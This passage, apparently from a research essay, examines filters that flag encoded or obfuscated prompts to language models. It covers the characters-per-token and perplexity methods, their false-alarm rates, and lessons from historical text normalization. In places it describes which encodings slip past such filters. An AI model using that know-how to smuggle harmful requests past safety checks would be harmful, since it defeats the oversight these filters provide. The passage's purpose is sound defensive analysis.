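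Some filters only detect that a text is unusual, without trying to recover the original. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes dividing the number of characters in a text by the number of tokens. The result is lower for enciphered text, which is split into more and shorter tokens. In one example, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits a 613-character passage into 128 tokens in English and 294 in Caesar cipher. The average falls from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1, below the paper's threshold of 2.92 for this tokenizer.

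The test used about 20,000 English prompts, each in its original form and in five altered forms: Caesar cipher, Base64, binary code, reversed text and text with digits in place of letters. The method distinguished original from altered prompts with at least 99.1 percent accuracy, using a separate threshold for each of four tokenizers.

Even so, most of the messages the filter flags in real use could be ordinary. With Qwen 3's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6 percent for four of the five alterations. This uniformity suggests that the filter wrongly flagged about 0.8 percent of ordinary prompts and made almost no other errors. At that rate, if one message in 1,000 were encoded, the filter would correctly flag about 100 of every 100,000 messages and wrongly flag about 800.

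Zychlinski and Kainan report that the filter is much worse at telling encoded text from ordinary messages when those messages are in Chinese or Arabic, because these languages, like encoded text, have few characters per token. They address this by first using GPT-2's tokenizer to recognize such scripts. This prevents false alarms, but they leave open what to do about altered text in those scripts, such as reversed Chinese.

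They did not test unusual spelling in Latin letters, such as romanized Hindi or old English. Mild variants should pass. For example, "capitall" is usually split into two tokens of about four characters each. Heavily respelled text and languages that are rare in a tokenizer's training data are more likely to fall below the threshold. If so, the people most often flagged would be those who already get worse service from language models.

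An older kind of filter measures how improbable a text is. A language model gives each token tᵢ a probability based on the tokens before it, and the filter calculates the perplexity of the n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Zychlinski and Kainan measured perplexity with three small models and found that it did not clearly separate encoded prompts from ordinary ones. One reason may be that some encodings are easy to predict. If each token in binary code were a single digit, there would be only two options, and the perplexity could hardly be much above 2. Predictability may also explain why the improbability filter in Maskey and colleagues' study blocked harmless Caesar texts but not Morse. Old spellings, by contrast, may have high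 perplexity for a model used to modern text, even when the model can interpret them.

Neither measure indicates whether a message is harmful, so it makes more sense to use them to choose which messages to decode than which to block. A programmer who pastes a Base64 string into a question would then get an answer after a short delay.

### What historical normalization suggests

A safety filter could follow the advice that Clérice and colleagues give for medieval manuscripts and keep several readings of a message, each with its probability. If r stands for a possible reading of a message, then

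P(harm | message) = Σᵣ P(r | message) × P(harm | r)

Suppose a message has two readings. The first has a probability of 0.9, and the guard estimates a 0.01 chance that it is harmful. The second has a probability of 0.1, and the guard estimates a 0.95 chance that it is harmful. The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.10. A filter that checked only the likelier reading would score the risk at 0.01 and let the message through, while one that used the more harmful reading would score it at 0.95 and block it. With the combined figure, the service could ask the user what they meant or answer cautiously. This approach is inferred from work on old texts, and its value for safety would depend on how accurate the probabilities are.

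The surrounding words rule out most possible readings, which helps keep the number manageable. The best evidence that context matters for safety comes from Tekgürler's work on an Ottoman memoir, where the filter apparently misclassified the old word for a workshop but Gemini, using the context, did not. But nobody seems to have measured how much context improves a harm filter on altered text.

A filter should also normalize a copy of the user's message and leave the original unchanged. Someone who asks why a password with a Cyrillic а doesn't work, or what "þurrh" tells us about Orm's pronunciation, needs an assistant that can see the original characters. In linguistics, Di Cristofaro similarly argues that a collection of texts has to stay faithful to what its authors wrote and readers saw, and shows that software can easily fail to do this. In one sentence with emojis and homoglyphs, a person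 counts eight words, while three standard programs count nine or 13.

The guard can then check both the original and the cleaned copy. This protects against mistakes in cleaning, but if either result can block a message, false alarms increase. Two checks that each wrongly flag 2 percent of harmless messages could together flag up to 4 percent. Górski and colleagues did not test this combination. For harm filters, the advice to keep both versions is based more on good practice than on experiments.

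Tests of normalization should also weigh errors by how much they change the meaning, as Bollmann did with misplaced accents in Spanish. For a filter, an error matters only if it changes the verdict, however many letters are wrong. Górski and colleagues come close to this by counting changed labels instead of wrong letters, but their measure treats a missed threat and a false accusation as the same kind of error. A better test would compare the filter's verdict on each automatically cleaned message with its verdict on a version restored by hand, and would count missed threats and false accusations separately.
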